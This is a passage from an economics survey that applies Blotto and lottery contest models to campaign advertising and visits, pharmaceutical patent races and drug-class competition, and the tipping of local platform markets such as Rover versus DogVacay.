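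Gordon and Hartmann estimated what would happen if Americans elected the president by direct national vote. Their model matches the advertising that candidates bought in 2000 and 2004, and it lets candidates raise or lower their total spending. Under a direct vote, every state would have had some advertising, and the variation between media markets would have fallen by 66% in 2000 and 89% in 2004. Total spending would have risen by 13% in 2000, when the popular vote was extremely close, but fallen by 54% in 2004. The drop in variation supports the conclusion of Colantoni and colleagues that winner-take-all states are the main cause of unequal campaigning. The changes in total spending count against the assumption of a fixed budget, at least for money, since donors and candidates respond to how much a vote is worth.

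Even when campaigns concentrate on known states, they can surprise each other in how they divide visits among them. Valles and Beaglehole studied the eight states that both tickets visited at least twice in 2020, where Biden and Kamala Harris made 45 visits and Donald Trump and Mike Pence made 61. When a simulated Democratic ticket responded to the actual Republican schedule, it visited five states more often than the Republicans did and almost abandoned the other three. A simulated Republican ticket had enough visits to beat the actual Democratic schedule in all eight.

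Those gains depend on seeing the rival's whole schedule in advance and on a model in which being slightly ahead in visits nearly guarantees winning a state. A real campaign might not want to randomise its plans even if its rival could exploit a fixed one. *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (2019) points out that each allocation in a mixed strategy may need costly preparation, and a party cannot rent offices and hire staff for dozens of plans it will probably never use.

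### How many votes a campaign changes

Strömberg estimated that a candidate gains about 0.4 percentage points in a state by spending one day there when the rival never visits. The estimated gain is 0.2 points for two days against the rival's one, and 0.3 points for ten days against seven, as in Florida in 2000. The estimates are imprecise, but an earlier study by the political scientist Daron Shaw implies a similar effect for one extra day.

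Devine found that Hillary Clinton's campaign visits to Pennsylvania in 2016 raised the Democratic vote there by 1.2 points. The evidence for a similar effect in Michigan was weak, and Trump's visits did not win him Pennsylvania, Michigan or Wisconsin. Effects this small suggest that a campaign cannot win a state just by outspending its rival, contrary to the highest-bid rule. They can still decide a close election, such as the 2024 race in Wisconsin, which Trump won by less than one point.

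Advertising is harder to assess because the two sides tend to match each other. Ridout and colleagues counted 481,900 broadcast advertisements for Harris after 22 July 2024 and 479,648 for Trump. If two campaigns cancel each other out, the result is the same whether advertising works well or not at all. Harris's side spent more on television and radio combined, $763 million against $655 million, and lost all seven battleground states. This does not show that the advertising failed, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without it. Under both the proportional rule and the 3/2 rule, two equally funded candidates match each other's choices in equilibrium, so both rules predict no net effect.

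### Elections with three or more parties

Many British, Canadian and Indian constituencies have three or more serious candidates, despite Duverger's law. A party can then win a seat with little more than a third of the vote, and different parties are competitive in different places. In the 2024 British general election, the Liberal Democrats won 72 seats with 12% of the vote, and Reform UK won 5 with 14%. The Liberal Democrats concentrated their campaign on seats where they were already strong. But their supporters were also less evenly spread than Reform UK's before the campaign, so it is impossible to tell from the seat totals how much of the difference came from campaigning.

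The many-player Blotto game predicts that parties with equal budgets will bid very little in most seats and heavily in a few. Head starts can also produce both parts of this pattern. The two explanations differ in whether a party's targets are predictable. If a party spends its money in the seats where it came a close second last time, its rivals can guess its targets, and its behaviour is closer to Strömberg's model than to a mixed strategy.

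British and Indian law also limits what each candidate may spend in a constituency, so a poorer party can match a richer one in its target seats by spending up to the limit. Borel's rules do not account for such limits. National advertising complicates this because it reaches every constituency instead of being spent in a particular one.

### Primaries held in sequence

Candidates for an American presidential nomination compete in states that vote over several months, so they can see early results before committing money to later states. A state's delegates can also be split among candidates. Democrats award delegates in proportion to votes among candidates who pass a threshold, and Republican rules vary between states.

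According to *On the Resource Allocation for Political Campaigns* (2020), Klumpp and Polborn (2006) analysed simultaneous and sequential contests with candidates who take the cost of campaigning into account. The order of the contests can matter a lot, as shown by an example in which two candidates compete in three states and whoever wins two gets a nomination that each values at 1. The lottery rule decides each state, and candidates keep what they do not spend. If all three states vote on the same day, each candidate spends 0.125 in each state, for a combined total of 0.75.

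If the states vote one at a time, the candidates have to reason backwards from the last. If each has won one of the first two states, the third decides the nomination, which is worth 1. Each candidate spends 0.25 there and has an even chance of winning, so a tie is worth 0.25 to each on average after spending. In the second state, the winner of the first is competing for the nomination instead of a tie, a difference of 0.75. The other candidate can gain only the tie, worth 0.25. The leader therefore spends three times as much as the other candidate and wins the second state 75% of the time.

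Both candidates know this when they compete for the first state, so each spends 0.164 there. Whoever wins it goes on to win the nomination seven times in eight, although the candidates started out equal and the states are worth the same. Average total spending falls to 0.64 because the contest often ends early. Just over half of that spending goes to the first state, compared with a third under simultaneous voting.

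## Drug research and patent races

Boix-Adserà and colleagues treat drug research as a Blotto game, assuming that the first company to develop a drug receives the patent and all the profits. Patent law gives each patent to one winner, but that winner rarely keeps all the profits, because rivals can sell different drugs for the same disease.

### What a patent covers

When two companies independently make the same invention, nearly every country gives the patent to the one that applied first. The United States adopted this rule in 2013; before that, it favoured whoever made the invention first. The patent usually lasts 20 years from the application, and its owner can stop anyone else from making or selling the invention. A company that applies a week late gets no patent, however much it spent. Patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months, so a company may keep spending for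 more than a year after its rival has applied.

The winner of a patent race still has no drug to sell. According to the health data company IQVIA, drugs that reached the US market between 1996 and 2015 took an average of 12.8 years from the patent application, and most candidates fail along the way. IQVIA also found that in nearly three quarters of cases, the organisation that patented a medicine was not the one that registered it for sale. Patents therefore seem to change hands often, and a company that loses a race may be able to buy or license what the winner found.

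Cornerstone Research's *Pharma Patent Challenges* (2026) notes that companies can obtain separate patents on a drug's active ingredient, its uses and its formulation. Because each patent covers an invention rather than a disease, none of them stops a rival from finding another compound that works in the same way. Squibb patented captopril, the first of the blood-pressure drugs known as ACE inhibitors, in 1977. By the time the economist Iain Cockburn wrote about these drugs in OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), at least 12 oral ACE inhibitors existed.

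If each compound is a battlefield, one company wins the whole prize, but the prize's value depends on who wins the neighbouring battlefields, whereas Borel's game assumes fixed values. If each disease is a battlefield, several companies usually share the prize.

In the European Union, a medicine for a rare disease is protected from similar compounds as well as identical ones. For ten years, regulators will not normally approve a similar medicine for the same condition, though a rival can still enter the market with one that is different enough or clearly better. Brabers, Moors and colleagues (2011), in *Does market exclusivity hinder the development of Follow-on Orphan Medicinal Products*, compared 26 rare disorders that had a follow-on product with 18 that did not.

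Makers of generic drugs compete for a prize more like a battlefield in Borel's game. In the United States, the first company to apply with a challenge to the original patent can win a 180-day head start before regulators approve later challengers. Companies that apply on the same day share this period, just as tied players share a battlefield. Cornerstone Research reports an argument that the head start leads generic companies to rush to be first and to challenge patents even when they will probably lose.

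### The chance of being first

Research spending buys a chance of discovery, not the discovery itself. Suppose each company's discovery arrives at a constant rate proportional to its spending. In any short period, a company that spends x then has a chance cx of succeeding, where c measures how productive research is. Whenever the first discovery comes, the chance that it belongs to company i is

cxᵢ / (cx₁ + cx₂ + … + cxₖ) = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ).

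The productivity of research cancels out, leaving the lottery rule, under which a company's chance of winning the patent equals its share of total spending. If three companies spend 60, 30 and 10, the one that spends 60 wins the patent 60% of the time.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analysed a more general race. Each company pays an amount x once at the start and receives a discovery rate h(x), which need not be proportional to x. Its chance of being first is its share of the companies' combined discovery rate. Returns may increase at low levels of spending, for example while a company is still equipping a laboratory, but they eventually diminish. The table shows how the odds depend on h(x).

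| Spending | Rate rises with the square root of spending | Rate proportional to spending | Rate rises with the square of spending | Highest-bid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 47% | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| 30 | 33% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 19% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Spending in a race also affects when the discovery comes. If all three companies double their spending, their odds stay the same but the average wait halves. Delay reduces what a patent is worth today, so the race is not quite constant-sum. In Loury's model, a prize worth W on the day of discovery is worth

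W × h(xᵢ) / (H + r)

to company i at the start, before subtracting its spending. H is the total discovery rate of all the companies and r is the interest rate, which reduces each company's expected prize just as one more rival would. When r is small compared with H, the lottery rule is a good approximation, and companies with fixed budgets should divide them in proportion to the drugs' values, as Friedman's advertisers do among regions.

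With a constant discovery rate, knowledge from earlier research also has no effect on a company's current effort, as Doraszelski (2003) points out. A company that has worked on a drug for five years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday and spends the same amount. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that this is hardly a race, because no company can pull ahead.

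If a drug needs several breakthroughs in sequence, a company can build a lead, and spending matters more. Suppose two companies spend 60 and 40, and each makes breakthroughs at a rate proportional to its spending. If the drug needs one breakthrough, the bigger spender wins 60% of the time. If it needs three, the bigger spender wins 68% of the time, because it has more chances to recover from bad luck. This rises to 81% with ten breakthroughs and more than 99% with a hundred. A long series of small, fairly predictable steps would therefore bring the race close to the highest-bid rule.

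These figures assume that neither company changes its spending during the race. If companies can see who is ahead, the one behind may give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that a follower may drop out even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it can jump ahead. An early lead could then decide a race that would otherwise have been close to even.

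### When unspent money keeps its value

A company can usually use research money for something else, such as paying dividends. Under the highest-bid rule, two companies competing for three drugs worth $20 million each would spend about $30 million each on average if they had plenty of money. If they had only $20 million each, they would spend all of it.

Under the lottery rule, the same companies would spend $15 million each in both cases. Kovenock and Roberson show that two companies with enough money each spend a quarter of the prizes' total value under this rule, compared with half under the highest-bid rule. They spend less because slightly outspending a rival is worth less when it doesn't guarantee a win. A $20 million budget would therefore restrict these companies under the highest-bid rule but not under the lottery rule.

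How much a company spends also depends on its rival's budget. If one company has $100 million and the other only $10 million, the richer company spends about $14.5 million under the lottery rule, because spending more would add too little to its chances to justify the expense. Each company still divides what it spends in proportion to the drugs' values, so the option of keeping money changes only the total.

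With more companies, each spends less but the total rises. For a single patent worth $100 million, if delay costs almost nothing, the lottery rule gives these figures:

| Companies | Spending by each ($ million) | Total spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |

Loury found the same pattern in the more general race, where more rivals mean less spending by each company but an earlier discovery. Loury also identified two kinds of waste. First, each company spends more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances. Second, too many companies enter the race, and when early spending brings increasing returns, they keep entering until no profit is left.

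A fixed budget rules out part of this waste, since companies that must spend all of it can waste it only by dividing it badly. Loury's race describes a company that can raise money for any promising project, while Borel's game better fits one whose laboratories and scientists are already in place.

### Products that need several patents

A company may need several patents to sell a product. Suppose a product worth $100 million requires two patents, and two companies compete for both under the lottery rule. If they spend equally on each patent, each company wins both a quarter of the time. Half the time, each wins one and neither can sell the product.

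In equilibrium, each company spends $12.5 million on each of the two patents, or $25 million in total. This gives it a one-in-four chance of winning $100 million, so on average it breaks even. If the product needed only one patent, each company would still spend $25 million but would make an average profit of $25 million. If it needed three, there would be no equilibrium in which both companies spend equal fixed amounts, because each would lose money on average and do better by staying out.

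Licensing removes the problem. Suppose that companies holding one patent apiece agree to sell the product and share the income equally. Each patent is then worth $50 million, whoever owns the other, so the contest splits into two ordinary ones. Each company still spends $25 million in total but makes an average profit of $25 million, because the product is always sold.

Drug companies can get around fragmented patents by trading rights, which IQVIA's figures suggest they often do, or one company may own all the patents on a drug. Cornerstone Research describes companies adding patents on uses and formulations late in a drug's development. These patents extend the original winner's protection without requiring it to win another race first.

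### What only the company knows

Companies rarely agree on which projects are promising, and they keep their laboratory results secret. This private knowledge can replace a mixed strategy. If a company spends most on its best projects, and its rivals don't know which those are, they can't predict its spending even though it never chooses at random.

Take two companies that can work on the same large set of drugs under the highest-bid rule. Each drug has a value between 0 and 1 to each company, which only that company knows. All values are equally likely, and the two companies' values are unrelated. If budgets need hold only on average, there is an equilibrium in which a company bids

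3v² × its average bid

on a drug worth v to it. It bids three times its average on a drug worth 1, and three quarters of the average on a drug worth 0.5.

To check this, suppose a company bids b times the average on a drug it values at v, where b is at most 3. It wins if the rival's value for the drug is below √(b/3), which happens with probability √(b/3). Raising b slightly increases the company's expected gain at a rate of v/(2√(3b)), which equals 1/6 for every drug when b = 3v². The company therefore gains nothing by moving money from one drug to another.

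Each drug goes to the company that values it more. On average, each company wins a value of one third per drug in the set, compared with one quarter if neither company knew its own values. Rivalry is therefore partly useful, because it matches projects with the companies best able to develop them.

### Whether drug companies respond to rivals

*Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested whether drug companies race each other. Ten companies, five American and five European, supplied confidential records of their spending on each research programme over 20 years. These companies did about a quarter of the industry's research worldwide. The records were detailed enough to separate work on ACE inhibitors, for example, from other heart research.

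The researchers compared each company's spending with its rivals' spending in the same area. Companies' spending might rise or fall together because they had all read about the same discovery, so the researchers also tracked the 100 most cited life-science papers each year. After they adjusted for such discoveries, rivals' spending was at most weakly related to a company's own. In his OHE chapter, Cockburn reports no correlation. The best predictor by far of a company's spending on a programme was its spending on that programme the year before.

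This counts against models in which one company's acceleration forces others to speed up, but not against Blotto games, where companies choose at the same time. Under the lottery rule, each company's equilibrium allocation depends only on its own budget and the drugs' values. Under the highest-bid rule, companies randomise independently. Neither version predicts a response to a particular rival.

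Steady spending fits the lottery rule better, since companies do not need to randomise under that rule. It could also fit the highest-bid rule if companies choose programmes at random, or from private knowledge, and then keep to them for years. If programmes are expensive to start and stop, budgets would be steady under either rule.

The second test is harder to reconcile with any Blotto model. If companies compete for a limited number of discoveries, one company's success should leave fewer for the others. Cockburn and Henderson measured success by important patents per dollar of research, counting a patent as important if the company had filed it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. A company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive, apparently because their discoveries helped its own research.

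In a constant-sum game, a rival's win is always a loss, but Cockburn concluded that drug research has "numerous prizes rather than one single winner-takes-all prize". Patents are an imperfect measure, though, since companies earn money from drugs, and the study covered discovery rather than clinical trials. Cockburn and Henderson also warned that other kinds of strategic behaviour could produce the same data. For example, if companies give up as soon as a rival takes the lead, their spending may be only weakly correlated even though they watch one another closely.

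### How quickly rival drugs arrive

Clinical trials give more support to the idea of a race. DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, studied 72 classes of similar drugs whose first member won US approval between 1960 and 1998, and found 235 later drugs in them. The median time to the first competitor fell from 10.2 years for classes that began in the 1970s to 1.2 years for those that began from 1995 to 1998.

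A competing drug that arrives within 15 months of the first is very unlikely to be an imitation begun after the first drug succeeded. The table gives the share of later drugs that had reached each stage of testing before regulators approved the first in their class. Phase II trials look for early evidence that a drug works, and phase III trials test it in larger groups of patients.

| First drug in class approved | Tested in humans | In phase II | In phase III |
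|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 17% | 3% | 3% |
| 1970s | 27% | 10% | 13% |
| 1980–1984 | 50% | 31% | 11% |
| 1985–1989 | 67% | 48% | 39% |
| 1990–1994 | 92% | 75% | 45% |
| 1995–1998 | 96% | 83% | 67% |

The sample contains only classes that eventually had at least two drugs, so it doesn't measure how often the first drug remained the only one in its class. The last row is based on about 20 drugs. DiMasi and Paquette found that in a substantial number of cases the first drug on the market had not been the first to enter trials. Companies that start behind can evidently overtake the leader, and an early lead doesn't always make rivals give up.

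DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, also examined patent filings and again concluded that companies race rather than imitate. The industry association PhRMA helped fund their work, and the industry has an interest in showing that later drugs aren't copies. The filing dates are harder to dispute than the conclusion that companies were racing, because several companies may pursue the same scientific lead at the same time without responding to one another. That would reconcile these results with Cockburn and Henderson's.

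DiMasi's group at Tufts University later compared 40 drug classes. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 90% of later drugs in classes that began between 2005 and 2011 had entered trials before the first drug was approved. For 1998 to 2011 as a whole, the figure was 66%, compared with 96% in the table's last row. Either the trend was less steady than it appears in the table or the two studies counted differently.

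Pharmafile reports that all the later drugs in the 40 classes had a patent application somewhere in the world before the first drug was approved, and 96% had one in the United States. Each company had won its own patent, so a patent on the first drug could not reserve the whole market. Two drugs can also be approved at almost the same time. In DiMasi and Paquette's list, US regulators approved the fertility drugs Gonal-F and Follistim on the same day in 1997, and the antibiotics Biaxin and Zithromax one day apart in 1991.

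### What the first drug earns

Being first still has advantages. *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, a review of drug markets, reports that the first drug in a class gains a significant lead in market share. It also cites studies in which prices fell only after a third drug arrived. Early entrants compete on quality, while later ones need lower prices to make up for a shorter record of use.

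Price comparisons can exaggerate the advantage of being first. *Trends in the costs of drugs launched in the UK* found that 28 days' treatment cost £768 at launch for drugs that were the first of their kind and £151 for later ones. But when each of the five diseases was analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant only for asthma and schizophrenia. Much of the overall gap probably arose because new kinds of drug were more common for diseases that are expensive to treat, such as colorectal cancer.

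A late entrant can also win most of the market. Lipitor was the fifth statin (a type of cholesterol-lowering drug) sold in the United States, but it became the world's best-selling drug. Managers told DiMasi and Paquette that companies increasingly aimed for the best drug in a class rather than the first.

Sharing the market reduces the reward for speed. Suppose two companies will each bring a drug to market in a class worth $100 million. If the first takes $60 million and the second $40 million, being first is worth an extra $20 million. Under the lottery rule, each company would spend $5 million trying to be first, compared with $25 million if the winner took everything.

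### Crowding into the same targets

Drug companies often work on the same target, the molecule in the body that a drug acts on. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports that 22,940 drugs were in development at the start of 2026. Mabion's *Gaps in Biopharma Drug Development Strategy*, citing an analysis by L.E.K. Consulting, reports that 38 targets account for a quarter of all drug-target pairings. Only 30 new targets entered development in 2024.

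L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) describes the choice of drug target as a trade-off between two kinds of risk. An established target has more science behind it than a new one, and a drug for it is less likely to fail early but will face more competitors. This resembles the enter-or-not version of the Blotto game, except that a battlefield may have no prize.

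When many companies pursue the same drug target, the losses are especially large if the target fails. Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman (2026) traced 30 cancer drugs that inhibit TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells. By November 2025, companies had abandoned eight of them after enrolling nearly 15,000 patients in trials, and regulators had approved none of the 30.

Zhang and colleagues put the failure rate for cancer drugs at 95%. If 30 drugs each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 79%. But drugs with the same target share a scientific hypothesis, and if it is wrong they will probably all fail. Under the lottery rule, somebody eventually wins, but when companies share a bad hypothesis, investing more does little to bring a successful drug closer.

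A rival's failure therefore makes the prize easier to win, because there is one fewer competitor, but it may also reveal that the prize doesn't exist. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how companies learn from competitors' failed projects, which can save them from repeating that work. Players in Borel's game can't learn this way because they commit their whole budgets before they see any results.

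### Whether there is too much duplication

Theory gives a reason to expect companies to crowd into the most valuable projects. Suppose two drugs are worth $80 million and $20 million, and companies with fixed budgets have $100 million to spend in total. Under the lottery rule, they put $80 million into the larger prize and $20 million into the smaller. If the cost of waiting for a drug is proportional to its value divided by the spending on it, the total cost of delay is proportional to

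80/80 + 20/20 = 2.

Companies that cooperated would divide the money in proportion to the square roots of the drugs' values, spending $66.7 million on the larger drug and $33.3 million on the smaller one. The total cost of delay would fall to 1.8. Rivalry makes it 11% higher because the last dollar spent on the larger drug mostly takes the patent away from another company rather than speeding up the discovery.

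This calculation leaves out what patients gain from having several drugs. About a third of the later drugs in DiMasi and Paquette's sample received a priority rating, which US regulators reserve for drugs that appear to offer a real improvement. Later drugs can also suit patients who respond badly to the first, and they often cost less. Of 20 drugs that entered existing classes between 1995 and 1999, 80% were cheaper at launch than the price leader, and the average discount was 26%.

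In *Innovation*, a survey of the economics of research, Bryan and Williams accept that races and the pursuit of rivals' customers can cause overspending. However, they report evidence that, across the economy, society gains much more from research than the companies that pay for it do. One estimate puts society's gain at no less than twice the private return. Such figures suggest that there is too little research in total, but they don't show that companies choose the right projects.

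Which drugs companies choose to research may be a bigger problem than how much research they do. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) linked drug candidates to later ones with similar molecules and found that novel candidates were more likely to inspire successful drugs. Other companies get part of that benefit, while the company that tries something new pays to evaluate it with little earlier science to rely on. A company that counts only its own profits will therefore favour familiar targets more than is good for patients, even if no rival is working on them.

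## Competition to dominate local markets

Companies expanding into new local markets, such as cities that no delivery service has reached yet, divide their capital among those markets. Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider this contest a Blotto game if each market tends to go to whichever company invests the most in it.

This might happen because of network effects, which make a service more useful to each customer as more people use it. Another possible reason is what the economist John Sutton called endogenous sunk costs, which a company chooses to take on and cannot recover, such as the cost of building warehouses. These costs rise as rivals try to outdo one another. Either network effects or sunk costs can leave a market with few companies, but not necessarily only one.

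### How a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose companies A and B offer similar services in one city, and A has a share s of the customers. Let D be how much more A has spent than B, a the effect of each extra unit of spending, and b the strength of the network effect. Since B has a share of 1 − s, A's lead in customers is 2s − 1. A customer chooses A if

aD + b(2s − 1) + personal taste

is greater than zero. Tastes vary, and as many customers lean towards A as towards B. If tastes follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that economists often use to model choices, A's share is

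s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aD + b(2s − 1)))).

A's share appears on both sides because each customer's choice depends on what the others choose. *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (2025) uses the same kind of demand in a fuller model, where platforms charge fees and serve two groups of users.

If the companies spend equally, an even split always solves the equation, but it may not last. Suppose A gains one percentage point of customers by luck. Near an even split, the formula implies that this larger network can sustain a gain of b/2 points. If b is less than 2, this is smaller than the original gain, so A's share drifts back to half, but if b is more than 2, A attracts still more customers and the market tips towards it.

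The table starts from an even split and assumes that A outspends B by enough that it would win 55% of customers if there were no network effects.

| Strength of the network effect (b) | A's share while it outspends B | A's share once spending is equal again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 85% | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |

When b is 3, a company with even a tiny spending lead eventually wins more than nine tenths of the customers in a new market, much as under the highest-bid rule. When b is 1, spending still affects each company's share, but both keep a large one.

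The highest-bid rule fits only new markets, where nobody has a lead yet. In an established market where A already has 93% of the customers and b is 3, B gains little by spending slightly more than A. To overtake A, B needs a spending lead larger than the one that would win it 60% of customers without network effects. Up to that point, A's share falls only to 79%. Any further spending by B tips the market, and B ends up with about 96%.

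Even in a new market, the bigger spender might lose if customers expect everyone else to choose its rival. With b at 3 and the spending lead in the table, the equation also has a solution in which A gets only 10%. The bigger spender wins reliably only if customers start out evenly divided and respond to the choices they see.

### Sunk costs and supermarkets

Shoppers gain little from other people using the same supermarket, but a few chains dominate most American cities. Sutton's theory offers an explanation.

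A larger market normally has room for more companies. Suppose entering a market costs $1 million and companies then compete for customers under the lottery rule. A market worth $25 million supports five equal companies, and one worth $100 million supports ten.

This changes if customers respond more sharply to spending. Under the power formula from the section on advertising, with r = 1.25, five equal companies would each spend a fifth of the market's value to attract customers and earn only that much back. With six companies, each would lose money. Doubling the market's value wouldn't make room for a sixth, because the companies would double their spending too.

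Supermarket chains invest in distribution systems so that they can stock a wider variety of products in each store. In *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, Ellickson (2007) analyzed data on every store in 51 markets that covered nearly the whole United States. Four to six companies made most of the sales in every market, regardless of its size. Larger markets had more companies, but the additional ones were small competitors with lower-quality stores.

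Sunk costs can explain why a city has few large supermarket chains, but a rule that gives the whole market to the highest bidder would leave only one. A chain that invests slightly less than the leader still keeps many customers, so the competition is closer to a contest for market share.

### What keeps a market from tipping

Some customers use more than one service, which economists call multi-homing. They belong to both networks, so they give neither company an advantage. If a fraction m of customers use both services, the network effect on the rest falls from b to b(1 − m). A market with b = 3 no longer tips once a third of its customers use both.

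Differences between the services also matter, because b measures the network effect relative to the variation in customers' tastes. If tastes varied twice as much, b would fall from 3 to 1.5, and both companies could survive.

When customers travel between cities, winning one city helps a company in others, whereas in Borel's game only the budget links the battlefields. Suppose a fifth of a network's value to customers comes from its users in other cities, and B has all of those users. With b = 3, A then starts with a disadvantage of 0.6 in the formula. To cancel it, A needs a spending lead that would win 65% of customers if there were no network effects.

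*Network Interconnectivity and Entry into Platform Markets* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) models an established platform that serves several markets and a newcomer that wants to enter one of them. An earlier version, Iansiti and Zhu's *Network Structures and Entry into Platform Markets* (2018), reports that when more buyers travel between markets, the established platform has less incentive to fight and the newcomer has more reason to enter. A plausible explanation is that travellers will keep using the established platform because they need it in other markets, so cutting prices to keep them would waste money. But the published 2021 version also describes cases in which travelling buyers help the established platform keep the newcomer out.

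### Rover and DogVacay

Rover and DogVacay were the two largest American websites for finding a pet sitter. In March 2017 Rover announced that it was buying DogVacay, and by early July it had shut down DogVacay and invited its users to move to Rover. Farronato, Fong and Fradkin used the merger to measure network effects in *Dog Eat Dog* (2022). They had records from both companies and could identify people who used both websites.

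Pet owners usually want a sitter nearby, and 79% of enquiries went to sitters in the owner's metropolitan area. Each area is therefore a largely separate market. Only 3.3% of buyers and 7.6% of sellers had completed transactions on both websites in the five years before the merger, but those sellers took part in 27% of all transactions. The formula for multi-homing (using both websites) treats all users alike, so counting only people would understate these sellers' importance.

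Farronato and colleagues compared zip codes where Rover had been weak with similar ones where it already had more than 80% of the market. If network effects exist, Rover's existing customers should benefit most where the merger brought in the most new users, and they did. Where Rover had previously held less than 20% of the market, its existing buyers made 26% more transactions after the merger. Where it had held between 20% and 60%, they made about 17% more. They posted more requests, though a given request was no more likely to lead to a booking.

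After DogVacay shut down, its customers' transactions fell by at least 10% relative to those of Rover customers whose network had grown by a similar amount. DogVacay customers who had repeatedly used the same sitter were especially likely to leave. Some probably made private arrangements with their sitters, while others could not find theirs on Rover.

These losses offset the gains. If one large network were better for customers than two smaller ones, total transactions should have risen most in areas the two companies had shared about equally, but the estimated increase there was not statistically significant. Results for new customers were similar, so the finding does not depend only on people who were used to DogVacay.

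The merger is therefore evidence of network effects, but also of differences between the companies that kept some customers from switching. Before it, the companies had coexisted for five years, and Rover's average share across zip codes was 53.6%. That average includes areas where one company or the other dominated, which tended to be more rural and less densely populated. Being first helped a little, as Rover's share was about 7% higher where it had made the first booking.

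DogVacay quickly overtook Rover nationally in overnight boarding, but Rover regained the lead around March 2015. DogVacay was reportedly struggling to match the money Rover had raised from investors when it agreed to be sold to Rover. The better-funded company eventually won everything, as a Blotto model would suggest, but it did so by buying its rival rather than defeating it city by city. Its budget was also not fixed, since investors could add to it during the contest.

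### Groupon and LivingSocial

Groupon and LivingSocial sold discounts at local businesses, so they also competed city by city. Kim, Lee and Park (2013), in *Platform Entry Strategy in Two-Sided Markets*, found that Groupon's deals performed better because it had more local customers. Yet LivingSocial's later entry led to intense rivalry.

A later version of the study reported that Groupon's larger number of customers explained its whole advantage in sales over LivingSocial. LivingSocial reduced that advantage in local markets by offering larger discounts and lower prices, and the advantage also shrank quickly as businesses repeated their promotions. The evidence about discounts is less secure than the evidence about network size, because the 2013 version had found no meaningful difference between the two companies' deal terms. Either way, Groupon's larger network gave it a lead in sales but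 did not let it capture the whole market in a city.

### Brands that lead in one region

Leads can last much longer in packaged goods such as coffee and mayonnaise, even though these have no obvious network effects. *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) examined US sales in more than a thousand product categories from 2006 to 2014. In the average category and city, the leading brand had 46% of sales and the top four brands together had 79%.

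The leader in one city may be weak in another. For the top national brands, the gap between a brand's highest and lowest share across cities averaged 41 percentage points, the same as the gap between 50% of sales in one city and 9% in another. Chicago Booth's *The Geography of Brands* reports that two companies appeared to dominate the national coffee market, but most local markets had one dominant company.

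These differences often result from the order in which brands arrived. Bronnenberg, Dhar and Dubé (2009), in *Brand history, geography and the persistence of brand shares*, traced that order for the top brands in six industries across the 50 largest US cities. They found that early entry typically determined which brand had the largest share, even though many of the brands had arrived about a century earlier. According to Bronnenberg and Dubé, a brand's share is about 20 percentage points higher in its home city than in markets more than 2,500 miles away.

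The comparison includes only surviving brands, so it does not show that entering early is usually enough to succeed. Bronnenberg and Dubé also cite a study of 100 product categories in which only 23% of the leading brands of 1923 still led nationally in 1997.

The purchases of people who move between states help explain why regional leads last. Another study that Bronnenberg and Dubé describe compared migrants' purchases with those of lifelong residents of their old and new states. About 60% of the gap between migrants and lifelong residents of the new state closed almost immediately after the move, presumably because shops, prices and advertising differed there. The remaining 40% took more than 20 years to fall by half. In the study's model, the influence of past purchases fades by only 2.5% a year.

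Habit therefore gives established brands a head start, much as loyal customers do. In *Entry in supermarkets and retail*, Schrimpf lists sunk costs as another possible explanation. An early brand may invest so heavily in advertising that a later one would have to spend a great deal to compete.

It is hard to tell which brand would have won if all had entered at once. Brands advertise more in the cities where they have larger shares, but this may not support the highest-bid rule, because high spending in a city may be a result of leading there. Chicago Booth reports that the order of entry also explains much of the variation in advertising. Advertising has only a small measured effect on the sales of established brands.

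Newcomers can still gain market share gradually. Fitzgerald and Priolo (2018), in *How Do Firms Build Market Share?*, found that food brands that successfully entered a regional market gained substantial share over their first four years without starting with unusually low profit margins. A model in which each firm spends once and the market is then settled leaves out this growth.

### Dividing a fleet among regions

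A ride-hailing company with a fixed number of cars has a clearer budget than one that can raise more capital. Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis (2024), in *A Blotto Game Approach to Ride-hailing Markets with Electric Vehicles*, modelled two companies that divide their fleets among regions of a city. If a company puts x cars in a region and its rival puts y there, its profit from the region is

Rx / (x + y + ε) − cx.

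R is the most the companies could earn together in the region, c is the cost of charging a car there, and ε represents customers who give up because the wait is too long. Without ε and the charging cost, this would be the lottery rule. These two terms mean the game is not constant-sum, because adding cars serves more customers but also costs more.

Maljkovic and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which neither company randomises. In one example, companies with 1,000 and 2,000 cars compete in a quiet region where R is 35,000 and a busy one where R is 120,000. Charging costs 10 per car in the quiet region, and the table shows what happens as that cost rises in the busy region.

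| Charging cost per car in the busy region | Small company's cars there | Large company's cars there | Small company's total profit | Large company's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 777 | 1,547 | 35,591 | 71,178 |
| 50 | 516 | 663 | 20,448 | 32,166 |
| 250 | 56 | 62 | 3,708 | 5,646 |
| 410 | 0 | 0 | 1,290 | 2,581 |

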